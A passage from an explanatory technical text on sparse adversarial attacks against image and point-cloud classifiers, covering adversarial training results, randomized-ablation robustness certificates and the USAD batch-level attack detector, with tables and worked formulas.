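Zhong and Liu used sparse-PGD for this purpose to train two CIFAR-10 networks. The first, sAT, uses the objective above, and the second, sTRADES, adapts a method that balances accuracy on unaltered images against stability under attack. Training allowed 120 changed pixels, but *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tests both networks with 20. The table gives their robust accuracy.

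| Attack | sAT | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 78.4% | 85.8% |
| PGD<sub>0</sub> | 75.7% | 85.1% |
| Sparse-PGD, better version | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| Sparse-RS | 35.2% | 61.4% |
| Gradient-guided Random Search | 34.8% | 58.0% |
| Sparse-AutoAttack and Gradient-guided Random Search combined | 31.9% | 56.3% |

sAT withstands 20-pixel attacks on at most 31.9% of images, but testing it only with sparse-PGD would suggest three quarters. Two other gradient attacks, σ-zero and PGD<sub>0</sub>, succeed even less often. Sparse-RS, which does not use gradients, finds most of the failures that sparse-PGD misses. It is part of sparse-AutoAttack, so the standard test would have revealed the weakness.

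A possible reason is that the networks' gradients are a poor guide to which pixels to change. On both networks, the effect that the gradient predicts for a new pixel correlates negatively with the true effect (−0.29 for sAT and −0.13 for sTRADES). Swaps that follow the gradient lower the margin only 0.6 to 0.9 times as often as random swaps. Training can reduce the loss on sparse-PGD's images by making the network harder to fool or by masking its gradients, and it seems to have done some of both here.

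The real gain is still substantial. On the nine networks trained against dense attacks, Gradient-guided Random Search reduced robust accuracy to at most 11.8% with the same budget. But separating this gain from the apparent one required attacks that work differently from the one used in training. The designers of Gradient-guided Random Search can't fully explain why it beats Sparse-RS by 3.4 percentage points on sTRADES, since none of their measurements of single changes shows an advantage for the gradient there.

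Most of the training methods for point clouds that Naderi and Bajić describe use dense attacks. One exception trains on a mixture of unaltered clouds, clouds with shifted points and clouds with dropped points, and adjusts the mixture based on the network's accuracy on each kind.

### Certificates from random subsets

A certificate proves that no change within the budget can alter the answer, so the defender does not need to guess which attack an opponent will use. One way to obtain a certificate starts from a crude defence described by Naderi and Bajić, a filter that deletes points at random, usually 500 of them. In a cloud of 1,024 points, the filter removes a single moved point 49% of the time and leaves about 18 of 36 moved points in place. One round of random deletion is therefore unreliable, but a vote over many rounds can be certified.

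Levine and Feizi (2020) developed this idea for images in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. Applied to a point cloud, the classifier sees only a random subset of $s$ points at a time, and the final answer is the class that wins the most votes over all possible subsets. If the attacker moves $k$ of the $N$ points, the share of subsets that contain at least one moved point is

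$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{N-k}{s} \bigg/ \binom{N}{s}.$$

All other subsets are identical before and after the attack, so their votes cannot change. Let $p_A$ be the winning class's share of the votes before the attack and $p_B$ the runner-up's. The attacker can at worst take $\Delta$ away from the winner and give it to the runner-up, so the answer is safe if

$$p_A - \Delta > p_B + \Delta.$$

If every vote that the winner did not get went to the runner-up, this becomes $p_A > \tfrac{1}{2} + \Delta$. With 1,024 points, 36 of them moved and subsets of 16, $\Delta$ is about 0.44, and the winner needs 94% of the votes. The size of the subsets makes a large difference:

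| Points per subset | Subsets with a moved point | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13% | 63% |
| 8 | 25% | 75% |
| 16 | 44% | 94% |
| 32 | 69% | No certificate possible |

Smaller subsets lower the required share of votes, but the classifier must then recognise a bed from four or eight points. With subsets of 16, even a unanimous vote cannot certify an answer against more than 43 moved points, but the winning class needs only 51.6% of the votes to be certified against one. The proof holds however far the point moves, so it covers the One Point Attack and any stronger attack that moves one point.

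Moving points is the hardest case for this defence, because each move removes an original point and adds a new one. If the attacker only adds 36 points, 57% of the subsets of the enlarged cloud contain none of them, and the winner needs 87% of the original votes. If the attacker only deletes 36 points, 72% is enough.

There are too many subsets of 16 points to classify them all, so the defender estimates the vote from a random sample. If 970 of 1,000 sampled subsets agree, the sampling error is about half a percentage point, and the certificate holds with high confidence but not with certainty. The defence also multiplies the computation needed for each classification by the number of subsets sampled.

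PointGuard applies the same majority vote to point clouds, as Naderi and Bajić explain. For images, Jia and colleagues derived almost tight certificates that a class stays among a classifier's top few predictions. A certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, and an attack on the same defended network gives an upper bound, so comparing the two would show how much uncertainty remains. An attack on an ordinary PointNet doesn't give that upper bound, because the voting classifier is a different model.

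### Detecting an attack in a batch

A defender may also try to detect an attack without undoing it. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of unaltered ones, looking for two differences in the features that the classifier computes just before its final layer.

The first difference is how widely the features spread. If $\ell$ measures the similarity of two images' features, from 0 to 1, the spread of a batch $Z$ is

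$$V(Z) = 1 - \text{the average of } \ell \text{ over all pairs of different images in } Z,$$

and the test statistic is $(V(X) - V(Y))^2$ for a reference set $X$ and a batch $Y$. If the average similarity is 0.40 in the reference set and 0.55 in the batch, the spreads are 0.60 and 0.45 and the statistic is 0.0225. The second difference is how much each image's features vary when the detector adds random noise to the image. USAD combines the two.

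To decide whether a difference is large enough, the detector mixes the two sets, splits them at random many times and recomputes the statistic each time. It raises an alarm if the real value exceeds 95% of the random ones. This limits false alarms to about one batch in twenty, as long as ordinary images still resemble the reference set. A harmless change, such as a new camera, could also trigger an alarm.

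Zhou and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images with sparse-PGD, changing 10, 20, 50 or 100 pixels per image. The spread test and the combined test both detected every attacked batch. Each batch contained 50 images, all attacked, as in their main tests. A sparse attack on short videos was harder to detect. The method caught 81.5% of the attacked videos without false alarms, though the videos came from only two classes.

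Detection becomes much harder when most images in the batch are unaltered. In a test with a dense attack and batches of 50, the combined method detected 90.0% of batches in which 40% of the images were attacked, but only 35.0% when the share was 20%. Zhou and colleagues show that when the share of attacked images is halved, about four times as much data is needed to keep the same rate of missed attacks. A single altered image would probably go undetected, and an alarm doesn't identify which images triggered it.

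Zhou and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the detector and tries to keep its statistic low while fooling the classifier. With batches of ten, the spread test's detection rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while the combined test still detected 81.8%. With batches of 20, the combined test detected 99.8%. However, this attack was dense. In the sparse-PGD tests, the attacker didn't try to avoid detection, so the perfect scores there apply only to attackers who don't know about the detector or ignore it.
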